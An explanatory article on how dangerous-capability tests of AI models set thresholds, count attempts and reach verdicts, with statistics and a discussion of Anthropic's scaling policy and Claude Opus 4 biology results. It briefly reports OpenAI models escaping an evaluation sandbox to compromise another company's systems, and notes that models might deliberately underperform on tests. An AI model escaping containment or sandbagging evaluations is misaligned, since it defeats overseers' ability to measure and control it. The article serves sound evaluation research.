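# Pass-or-fail criteria for dangerous-capability tests of AI models, and how prompts and grading change the verdict

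## What a dangerous-capability test consists of and what its verdict means

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic run them before releasing a new model and publish results in system cards or model cards. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests.

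In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) laid out much of the programme for dangerous-capability testing. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and they separated what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Dangerous-capability tests measure only what it can do. They argued that the results should inform whether a developer starts, delays or pauses a training run, whether it releases a model and with what guardrails, what it reports to outsiders, and how tightly it guards the model against theft.

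Developers usually test their own models. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026), much of the testing still happens inside the companies, even as they call for independent assessment. The company that wants to release a model therefore often chooses the tasks, the grading and the pass mark, so it matters a good deal how much those choices can change the verdict.

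### One test, from threat to action

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and worries about cyberattacks. It can observe how many exercises the model solves, but it has to make several judgments to infer from that whether people will get hurt.

A dangerous-capability test begins with a threat, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes by an actor, a way of doing harm and a target. The paper advises starting with the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. For example, a developer might choose a person with no security training who wants to break into a regional hospital's network and hold its files to ransom. A criminal gang would need much less help from the model, because it already has money, tools and some expertise. The central point of *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation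 for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, is that the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, an expert and a state.

The next step is to set a capability threshold, the level of real-world ability at which some precaution is required. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defends such thresholds because capability, though an imperfect proxy for risk, is easier to measure. The developer writes that the model must not let an untrained person attack a hospital network as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. This wording leaves open how often and how quickly the attack must succeed. It also leaves open whether the comparison is with an untrained person who has a search engine or one who has last year's models. That choice affects the measured uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would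 otherwise have. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same difficulty for biology, where a threshold may depend on whether a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm.

Nobody can run the real attack as a test, so the developer needs proxy tasks. It collects 50 "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system and retrieves a hidden string. These exercises cover finding and exploiting flaws, but they include no hospital staff to deceive and no defenders who notice the intrusion. Making tests more realistic can also be dangerous. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation got out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

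The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. The developer puts the model in a scaffold (software that gives it tools, memory and instructions), removes its tendency to refuse, and allows one attempt per task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the target at what a motivated bad actor could get out of the model. It cites work by Glazunov and Brand that raised scores on one cyber test by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Developers can always try something further, and how much effort is enough remains an open question.

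Grading looks easy here because a program can compare strings. In many other tests, a human expert or a second language model grades free-text answers against a rubric, and graders of every kind make mistakes. For this reason, Anthropic rated the scoring reliability of its own set of 33 bioweapons questions as low in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The developer now combines the 50 marks into one number, the share of tasks solved, counting each task equally. It could instead have given credit for partial progress, or looked only at the ten hardest tasks. A model that solves 20 easy tasks and none of the hard ones gets the same 40% as a more worrying model whose 20 solved tasks include hard ones.

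The criterion turns that number into a verdict. Under the developer's rule, a model that scores 50% or more reaches the threshold. The choice of 50% needs a justification, because an attacker who can try a hundred hospitals does not need to succeed at half of them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) works through an example with a much lower criterion, in which code spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. The justification for the criterion is what published reports most often leave out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes companies for usually not explaining why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

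Finally, if the model reaches the threshold, the developer delays the release until stronger safeguards are in place, perhaps under an if-then commitment it published beforehand. Because tests take time and training continues between them, a developer may also set its criterion below the real threshold as a safety buffer.

### "Pass", false alarms and missed dangers

"Pass" has two opposite meanings in this field, sometimes in neighbouring paragraphs. It can mean that a model is safe, as when a product passes a safety test, or that the model has succeeded at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a system in a cyber exercise. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, failure on the task suite supports the claim that a model is safe, and in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, meeting the "pass condition" signals that the model is close to being dangerous. It is clearer to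 say that a model reaches a threshold or stays below it.

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm places a model above the threshold when it is actually below, which leads to delay and unneeded safeguards. If the model has the capability but the test places it below the threshold, the error is a missed danger, and a harmful capability becomes available to others. Nobody can reverse this if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

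Rule-out tests miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. The tester uses proxy tasks that are easier than the real harm, so a model that fails them very probably could not cause the harm either. Most of the tests in Anthropic's system card are of this kind. The inference holds only if the harm requires the tested skill and the model fails because it lacks that skill. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore recommends that the model fail the proxy tasks even after developers have trained it specifically to do them.

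A model's success on a rule-out test proves little, because the test is easy by design. To show that a danger is present, evaluators need what Anthropic calls a rule-in test, which has a higher bar and typically includes a trial in which people attempt a task with and without the model. For its long virology tasks, Anthropic set the rule-out line at 50% and the rule-in line at 80%, with further evaluation required for scores in between. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Anthropic released the model under the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it then used, and wrote in the accompanying report that it had not determined whether the model required them.

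Missed dangers are harder to notice than false alarms, because no one investigates a test that found nothing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models missed dangers mathematically. Each test has some chance of detecting a danger that exists, and the worst danger detected serves as a lower bound on the AI model's ability. If the chance of detection drops to 10% above some level of capability, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, the estimate falls further and further behind the AI model's actual ability. The paper assumes that tests never raise false alarms, though real tests do so as well as missing dangers.

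### Sampling error at the line

Even a test with a perfect grader and well-chosen tasks gives false alarms through luck alone. Suppose the developer's model would, over an unlimited supply of similar exercises, solve 45% of them. It is below the line. In a run of 50 tasks, if each is an independent draw with a 45% chance of success, the probability of at least 25 successes is

P(X ≥ 25) = Σ C(50, x) · 0.45^x · 0.55^(50−x), summed over x = 25 to 50, ≈ 0.28.

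Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This model would reach the threshold in more than a quarter of test runs. A model with a true rate of 55% would stay below it in about 20% of runs. The two error rates differ only because a score of exactly 25 counts as reaching the threshold. If the developer had written "more than 50%" instead of "50% or more", the two figures would be swapped.

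*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a success rate s on n tasks as √(s(1−s)/n), which is 7 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so a measured 45% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 59%. With 500 tasks instead of 50, the chance of a false alarm for the 45% model drops below 2%.

That assumes the tasks are independent, but tasks often come in families. If the developer built its 50 exercises as five variations on each of ten weak systems, and the model always solves all of a family or none of it, the 50 tasks provide only as much information as ten. The false-alarm rate then rises to about 50%. Real tests fall between full independence and this all-or-none case. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three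 times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Running each task several times reduces the variance that comes from luck in the model's answers, but not the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the total variance.

The developer could also shift the burden of proof by declaring the model below the threshold only when the whole 95% interval lies under 50%. The model would then have to solve 18 tasks or fewer, whereas the original rule allowed 24. Statistics can't settle which rule to use, because the choice depends on whether it is worse to miss a model above the threshold or to flag one below it.

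### One attempt or ten

The number of attempts affects the result far more than sampling error does. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, so its pass@10 is about 65%. A model with that 10% rate on each of the developer's 50 exercises would solve about five with one attempt at each, far below the threshold. With ten attempts at each, it would solve about 33 and reach the threshold almost every time.

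To estimate pass@k from data, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, make n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, count the c that succeed, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain no success. The final score is the average result over tasks. The shortcut of putting the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives estimates that are too low on average. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimator gives a pass@10 of 76% and the shortcut gives 65%. The gap closes as n grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the same estimator.

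Two models with the same average success rate can have different pass@k scores. If a model solves a tenth of the tasks every time and the rest never, its average success rate is 10%, and its pass@10 is also 10%. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If Codex had a 28.8% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them.

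The right k depends on the threat. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best attempt. An intruder has something close to an oracle because he can see whether he got in, though his failures may alert the defenders. Someone following a laboratory protocol may not learn for weeks that it was wrong. On a set of creative-biology questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers counted. Anthropic relied on the average, reasoning that an adversary could not tell which answers were correct. That seems right for those questions, but the average would be the wrong measure for many cyber tasks.

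### Reproducible, robust, valid

A verdict can be reliable in three senses. It is reproducible if running the same protocol again gives the same verdict. It is robust if reasonable variants of the protocol, with other prompts, budgets or graders, give the same verdict. It is valid if it is correct about whether the model has the capability that the threshold describes.

The developer's test could easily be reproducible without being robust or valid. The model that solves each exercise in 10% of attempts will score below 50% in run after run if it gets one attempt per exercise. Allowing ten attempts reverses the verdict, so the verdict is not robust, and if a real intruder could keep trying, it is not valid either. Leaked answers produce the opposite error just as consistently, because a model that saw the solutions in training reaches the threshold every time without having the skill. *EvalSafetyGap*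 (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can keep reproducing a score while covering too little of what it is meant to measure.

A robust result can still be invalid, because all the variants of a test may share a blind spot. The developer could try 20 prompts, three scaffolds and two graders and find the model below the line every time. But if all 50 exercises concern websites, they would not show whether the model could exploit a weakness in the hospital's staff accounts. Gaps in coverage can be large. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. To catch such problems, reviewers using the scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) check whether a study distinguishes the ability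 it targets from similar ones and addresses other explanations for its results, such as memorisation.

A verdict can also be valid with neither of the other properties. If the exercises happen to track the real threat well, the model with a true rate of 45% is below the threshold, and a run in which it solves 23 tasks gives the correct verdict. But the next run has more than a one-in-four chance of giving the opposite verdict, and a slightly better prompt might also change the result. An outsider who sees only the first run cannot tell that its verdict was right.

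## Tripwires and declared assumptions as ways to agree on a criterion before the test

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will probably also disagree about a mixed test result, with some pointing to the tasks the model solved and others to the tasks it failed. Several authors have therefore proposed that developers, critics and governments decide what would count as danger, and what would follow from it, before anyone sees a score.

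### If-then commitments and tripwires

Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky helped to work out the idea in 2023 and explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. According to the primer, people can support such a commitment without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent, as long as they agree that a certain situation would require certain safeguards. Someone who thinks it will be 30 years before a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon expects the commitment to burden developers very little until then, while someone who expects such a model next year gets a promise that the safeguards will be ready.

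They still have to agree on X. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls X a tripwire and lists what makes a good one. A plausible threat model must connect the capability to harm beyond the risks society already faces. The safeguards must be hard to put in place, since a developer can adopt easy ones without waiting for a trigger. The potential damage without them must be very high, which he puts at a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The description must be concrete enough to guide the design of a decisive test, and the capability should be one that might emerge relatively soon.

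The hospital threshold in the earlier example, which concerns attacks by untrained people, does badly on damage. One ransom attack would cause far less than $10 billion in damage, which is roughly what the 2017 NotPetya attack cost worldwide. Thousands of untrained attackers might do that much harm, but hospitals would react to the early cases. Karnofsky makes the same point about fraud, where banks would probably improve their detection before losses grew too large. His own two cyber tripwires are far more demanding. One is a model that raises a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services, and the other is one that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable new vulnerabilities. Even for these, he thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker than for some of his other tripwires, which concern chemical and biological weapons,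 persuasion and the automation of AI research.

Some of his tripwires also specify a date for the baseline, which company thresholds often leave open. His tripwire for advanced weapons compares a state programme that has the model with a well-resourced team of top experts as of 2023, and one version of his AI research tripwire compares the pace of progress with that of 2022–2024. He presents the list as a sketch based only on informal damage estimates. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

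### Limit evals

In 2024, company thresholds used vague phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". The vagueness mattered little while models failed easy tests, because they were far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once a model does well on the easy tests, people who read the phrase differently will reach different verdicts.

Karnofsky proposes attaching a "limit eval" to each tripwire, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, capable people without relevant expertise would try a harmless laboratory task about as hard as producing a weapon, some with the model and some without it. For state-level cyber operations, experts typical of a mid-ranking state programme would use the model to attack consenting organisations, and the testers would check whether the attacks matched what top programmes have achieved.

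A model that does well on a limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled test differs from the real world. But nobody would have a practical way left to show that the capability was missing, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as if it were probably there. Even if nobody ever runs the limit eval, evaluators can use it to design cheaper rule-out tests, choosing tasks that any model able to do well on the limit eval could also do. A template from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, similarly relies on cheap tests. A developer may keep to light measures while its models score substantially below both human experts and the frontier models of early 2024 on low-cost benchmarks. Stronger measures take effect once this or any of the template's other conditions fails.

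An easily made commitment becomes harder to keep as models approach the tripwire. Anthropic (2026) replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contained its if-then commitments, with a third version in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports two of the company's reasons: less responsible rivals could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone, and the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, advocated the change. Zvi Mowshowitz's critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Karnofsky now considers specific commitments a mistaken strategy and prefers aspirational goals.

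The problem with incentives is also a reason to let someone other than the developer declare the verdict, and the problem with rivals is a reason for developers or states to adopt a criterion together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes separate recommendations for the whole industry. Agreeing on a line in words is easier than agreeing on how to tell when a model has crossed it. In 2024, scientists from several countries called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. Two governments could endorse this red line and still disagree about whether an engineer keeps to it by approving a week of automated experiments with one click.

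### Assumptions a developer would have to declare

An if-then commitment takes effect when a test finds a dangerous capability. If the test doesn't find one, the developer goes ahead. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that going ahead rests on assumptions that usually stay implicit. They propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts.

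For a model that already exists, they list three assumptions:

- **Threat coverage:** the evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- **Valid proxies:** a model that fails the proxy tasks could not do the harmful thing either.
- **Adequate elicitation:** the model did not fail merely because the evaluators used it badly.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three assumptions when the concern is misuse by people. The evaluators would have to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do, which is hard if the attacker is a state. They would also need advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusal training. The assumptions are much harder to justify for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. Such a model could find a way to cause harm that no human had thought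 of and that needs none of the tested skills, or it could deliberately underperform on the tests.

Developers also use tests to judge whether it is safe to train the next, more capable model. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when a model shows them. This works only if the dangerous capability cannot arise without the precursor, and if the two appear far enough apart for a test to catch the precursor first. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously, because no method exists for predicting the order in which capabilities will appear or the gaps between them. They add that forecasters have no track record of predicting capabilities from such tests, and that threat modelling is too immature to cover the misuse of future models, let alone harm those models might cause on their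 own. They are more hopeful that evaluators could track what goes into new models, such as computing power, data and algorithms, if developers have to report it honestly.

Under the rule Barnett and Thiergart propose, development stops if tests show unacceptable danger, if the developer declares no assumptions, or if the experts find its justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge it very probable that the assumptions hold. Given Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about the assumptions, this rule could halt much frontier development without any alarming test results. A sceptic about AI risk who would sign an if-then commitment has little reason to accept such a rule.

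The list of assumptions is easier to accept than the rule attached to it. Suppose a developer writes, "We assume that nobody can attack a hospital with this model unless the model can solve half of these exercises." Critics can then dispute a specific claim, and the developer has to defend it or change the test.

### What a failed task can show

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might succeed with a better prompt, better tools or further training.

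Their main example involves buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker overwrite a computer's memory. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Models can also learn from material in their prompts. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might complete the whole task if given good instructions, and testing the parts separately would not reveal this.

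The best reply is that a developer judging the risk of misuse only needs to know what real attackers could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could establish this in principle if they were better at elicitation than the attackers, and they think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs. A well-funded team can remove refusals, fine-tune the model on the task and check whether more effort still raises scores. The jump from 5% to 71% is a reason to distrust a quick first test, but it does not show that a thorough one would miss as much.

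The reply fails if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then do everything the evaluators did, with more time. It is also weak against state attackers, whose skills are largely secret, and against a model that hides its abilities. Fine-tuning may force such a model to show what it can do, but only on tasks for which people can supply correct examples, which excludes attacks that no human has discovered.

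So the reply works best for a well-guarded model and an amateur attacker, as in the hospital case, and even then the developer has to do the work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' policies, and it gives one framework 50% on justifying its elicitation. The framework names prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as methods but offers no evidence that these match real attackers' efforts.

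### The highest danger any test detects

The formal model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* makes it possible to calculate how far tests might lag behind an AI model's abilities. The paper places all dangers on a single scale. The AI model's true level at time t is y_t, and the estimate ŷ is the highest level at which any test detects a danger. A function r(y) expresses how sensitive the tests are at level y. For the estimate to land at y, a test at that level must detect the danger and all the tests between y and y_t must miss. It follows that the probability of an estimate no higher than y is

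F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to y_t.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability that the estimate falls short by more than d is e^(−kd), and the average shortfall approaches 1/k as the AI model improves. The paper's illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and its numbers correspond to k = 2 for a good set of tests and k = 0.5 for a poor one. On average, the good tests detect the crossing once the AI model is 0.5 beyond the threshold. The poor tests detect it at about 1.5, and there is an 8% chance that they never do. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never detecting the crossing rises to about 40% for the poor tests and 10% for the good ones. If the developer also raises the threshold into this poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80% for both. A developer that raises its threshold without building harder tests is therefore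 likely to get a reassuring verdict whatever its AI model can do.

In this model, the estimate ŷ can never exceed the true level y_t, so any error is an underestimate. The paper calls the resulting bias positive, but its formula, the expected estimate minus the true level, makes it negative or zero. The error is one-sided because the paper assumes that tests never raise false alarms, which keeps the mathematics tractable.

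Even rare false alarms matter a lot here because the estimate is the highest danger detected. Suppose an AI model is below the threshold, and a developer runs 20 tests for dangers above it, each with an independent 2% chance of a false detection. The probability of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, and adding more tests to close gaps in coverage raises it. The highest detected danger is a valid lower bound only if that detection is correct.

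The developer could require a second detection on a fresh task at the same level. If errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm across the 20 tests falls below 1%. But if each test detects a real danger only half the time, both will detect it only a quarter of the time, and the second test is no protection if it shares a faulty grader with the first. It is best to choose between these rules before the test. One barrier to good testing that the paper lists is that people dismiss early warnings as false positives and then work to justify the dismissal, especially under a tight deadline.

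### Pre-registration

Other sciences have a procedure for making such choices early, called pre-registration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Psychologists took it up after many published findings failed to hold when others repeated the experiments. In a large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did.

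Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes the same procedure for experiments on how AI agents behave. She argues that the temptation to search for a good result is especially strong in this field because trying another setup takes seconds and costs pennies. To demonstrate the problem, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate, in 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have chosen combinations to report human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse. Researchers using Vaccaro's template must specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on tokens and retries, the grading model and its prompt, and the treatment of refused or malformed answers. They must also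 disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot runs.

Her proposal needs a change to suit dangerous-capability tests. Trying 15 prompts and reporting only the one that worked is misleading in a behavioural experiment, but in a capability test, a prompt that gets the model to break into a system is good evidence that the model can do it, and elicitation is meant to find such prompts. A registered plan for a capability test should set a minimum amount of searching and separate the search from the measurement, so that lucky runs during the search do not inflate the score. Engineers can tune the prompts and the scaffold on practice tasks, then run the final version on tasks they have never seen.

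Other proposals call for commitments at different stages. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* recommends pre-registering new tests near the threshold, along with the results expected if current estimates are accurate and those expected if they are biased. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, includes a question on whether the designers published a time-stamped plan before building the evaluation. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) warns that adjusting a threshold after seeing the outcomes can make a safety framework look more effective than it is. Setting the threshold beforehand forces people to decide how many safe systems they are willing to block to stop risky ones.

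### A worked specification

Suppose the developer with the hospital threshold expects its new model to be harmless, a government institute expects it to be dangerous, and both sign the following specification before the test.

| Item | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Threat | A person without security training spends up to $2,000 on using the model to break into a hospital network and encrypt its files. |
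| Model | The release candidate, with a digital fingerprint of its weights on record, after further training to remove refusals. |
| Tasks | 40 simulated hospital networks with unrelated weaknesses. An outside firm builds them and shows them to neither party. |
| Tools | A command line, standard security software and an offline copy of public documentation. Engineers from both parties tune the scaffold on ten practice networks for three weeks and then freeze it. |
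| Budget | $200 of computing and 12 hours for each attempt. |
| Attempts | Ten per network, each on a fresh copy. The model breaches a network if at least one attempt succeeds. |
| Grader | A program checks whether the model has encrypted a marked file. Two people read the log of every success. |
| Invalid runs | An attempt is invalid if the network crashes, the model refuses, or it gets to the file through a fault in the test software. The firm repairs the fault and repeats the attempt. If more than 20 attempts remain invalid, the developer must treat the model as reaching the threshold. |
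| Disputes | Three reviewers, one from each party and one whom both accept, decide by majority within five days. They see the logs but not the running total. |
| Threshold | The model reaches the threshold if it breaches 8 or more of the 40 networks. |
| Consequence | If the model reaches the threshold, the developer delays release until an outside team has tried for two weeks, without success, to get past the safeguards. If it stays below, the developer may release it. The verdict lapses after six months or after any further training. |

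The threshold of 8 is a compromise, but both parties can calculate its error rates. A model that would breach 10% of such networks in the long run has about a 4% chance of reaching the threshold by luck, and one that would breach 30% has about a 6% chance of staying below it. For a model near 20%, the verdict is not much better than a coin toss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* prefers graded results, such as milestones within a task, to a bare pass or fail. The parties could record how far each failed attempt got, as a warning about the next model, without letting it affect this verdict.

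Suppose the model breaches 11 networks, but only three of them on the first attempt. Without the specification, the developer would report a success rate of 8% and the institute 28%, and each could defend its figure. The specification sets the number of attempts at ten, which the attacker in the agreed threat could make, so the success rate is 28%.

The reviewers then find that in four of the 11 networks, every success depended on a password that the test software had left in a shared file. Without those four, the model has breached seven networks and stays below the threshold. The institute could argue that a good intruder looks for stray passwords, and the developer could answer that no real hospital would have had this one. The rule on invalid runs makes that argument unnecessary. The firm removes the password and repeats the attempts, and the model breaks into two of the four networks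 by other means. This brings the total to nine, which is enough to delay the release.

The specification would be less helpful if the model had breached only five networks. The institute's head of security might object that most of the intruders she has dealt with got in by phoning the help desk and pretending to be a doctor. The simulated networks have no help desk, so if the model can coach a novice through that phone call, its failure on the 40 networks is weak evidence that hospitals are safe. The developer can reply that the institute signed the specification, which permits the release at this score. But the two sides would still disagree about whether the model is dangerous, even if they had declared beforehand that they assumed every attack would start with a software flaw. Settling that would take something closer to a limit eval, in which novices with the model try to talk their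 way into the network of a hospital that has agreed to take part.

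## Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold and the move to "cannot rule out"

The developer and the institute in that example are invented, but Anthropic set out a real criterion in September 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It promised to pause training or delay release if a later model reached ASL-3 before the safeguards for that level were ready. A model could reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help, or by substantially raising the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon.

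### A number for autonomy but none for biology

Only the autonomy criterion had a numerical threshold. Engineers would give the model tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours and spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt. The five sample tasks included writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended computers and planting a backdoor in an open-source language model. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic made the rule for passing a task lenient because it expected that engineers could easily improve a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts.

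Anthropic also meant the threshold to be below the level it was worried about. It measured the gap in effective compute, roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. The tests were supposed to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model, and Anthropic would repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model just under the threshold at one check would therefore still be below the dangerous level at the next. The factor of six was only an aim, because Anthropic had no dangerous model to check it against.

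Under the policy, Anthropic judged a model's biological risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. The baseline excluded other companies' language models, so that a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one from a rival. Anthropic planned to work out with biosecurity experts which attacks were plausible, which abilities would make them much more likely, and then which test results would reveal those abilities. It warned that people disagreed about every step, and it was not yet publishing its first results.

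Even the numerical threshold for autonomy was ambiguous. One passage of the policy defined the dangerous capability as 50% success on the tasks, while another described 50% as a conservative setting that created the safety buffer. A model that scored 50% had therefore reached the threshold on the first reading but was only approaching it on the second. This mattered when Anthropic reported its promised risk assessments in the *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024). Anthropic called the trigger score a "yellow line", which a critic took as a retreat from the policy. Someone at Anthropic replied that only the terminology had changed, and the critic later withdrew part of the charge because the policy had been unclear. Anthropic had also replaced the sample tasks, and it conceded that one could read its policy as requiring a formal update first.

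The policy also left room for judgement. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were in place, Anthropic had to pause training, but it could then conclude that the test was overly conservative, write a new one and resume. Before resuming, it had to revise the policy publicly, with its board's approval.

### From one success in ten to an average

By May 2025, when Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it had stopped applying the one-in-ten rule to its main tests of software engineering and AI research. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, pointed this out in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Its objection, which does not concern the biology tests, was that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although real users can often try several times and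 keep the best result.

Anthropic ran many of these tasks repeatedly, but it often averaged the results, whereas the 2023 rule would have counted any success. In one task, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model, and the threshold was a fourfold speedup. Anthropic reported an average of 2.99 for Claude Opus 4, which is below the threshold, but the best run was above it, so the result depended on which of the two figures was used.

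The effect is harder to calculate on a set of 42 hard programming problems, because the average score does not show how much the solved problems varied between runs. Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 problems per run over ten runs, and the threshold was more than half. Under the 2023 rule, solving 21 different problems across the ten runs would have been enough. If the model solved nearly the same problems every time, the total would be about 17, still below the threshold. If it instead always solved 14 problems, had a 10% chance of solving each of 26 others and never solved the last two, the average would again be 16.6, but the ten runs together would solve about 31 problems, well past the threshold.

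Google DeepMind once made the opposite change. According to AI Lab Watch, the company first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Averages can still be the right choice. By 2025, Anthropic's threshold for software engineering concerned whether a model could reliably do most tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours, and one success in ten is not reliable. The 2023 threshold concerned a model that might copy itself, where one success could be enough. A company that changes the capability it tests for has good reason to change how it counts successes, but it should report both counts so that outsiders can tell how much of the verdict comes from the model rather than the counting method.

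### The biology tests of Claude Opus 4

By 2025 Anthropic had worded the biological threshold more precisely. A model reached it if, compared with the tools available in 2023, it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic used seven biology tests for this threshold, most of which had their own cutoff.

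| Test | Line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in which people plan how to acquire a bioweapon | Acceptable risk up to 2.8× uplift, significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Conversations with biosecurity experts over three days | No fixed line | Substantially more risk at some steps, with critical errors | Some improvement, with critical errors |
| Two long virology tasks | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
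| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average expert score | Above the line | Above the line |
| 33 questions on bioweapons | Expert level or better on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that gets past synthesis companies' screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | None | None |
| Four sets of laboratory-biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Close to human level |

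Claude Opus 4 was above the upper line on one virology task and above the expert average on the image questions. It was between the lines on the other virology task and below the line on the remaining tests that had one. The system card gives no formula for combining these results. If one test above its line were enough, Opus 4 would have reached the threshold, but so would the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already beaten the experts on the image questions. Opus 4 would have fallen far short if a model had to be above the line on every test.

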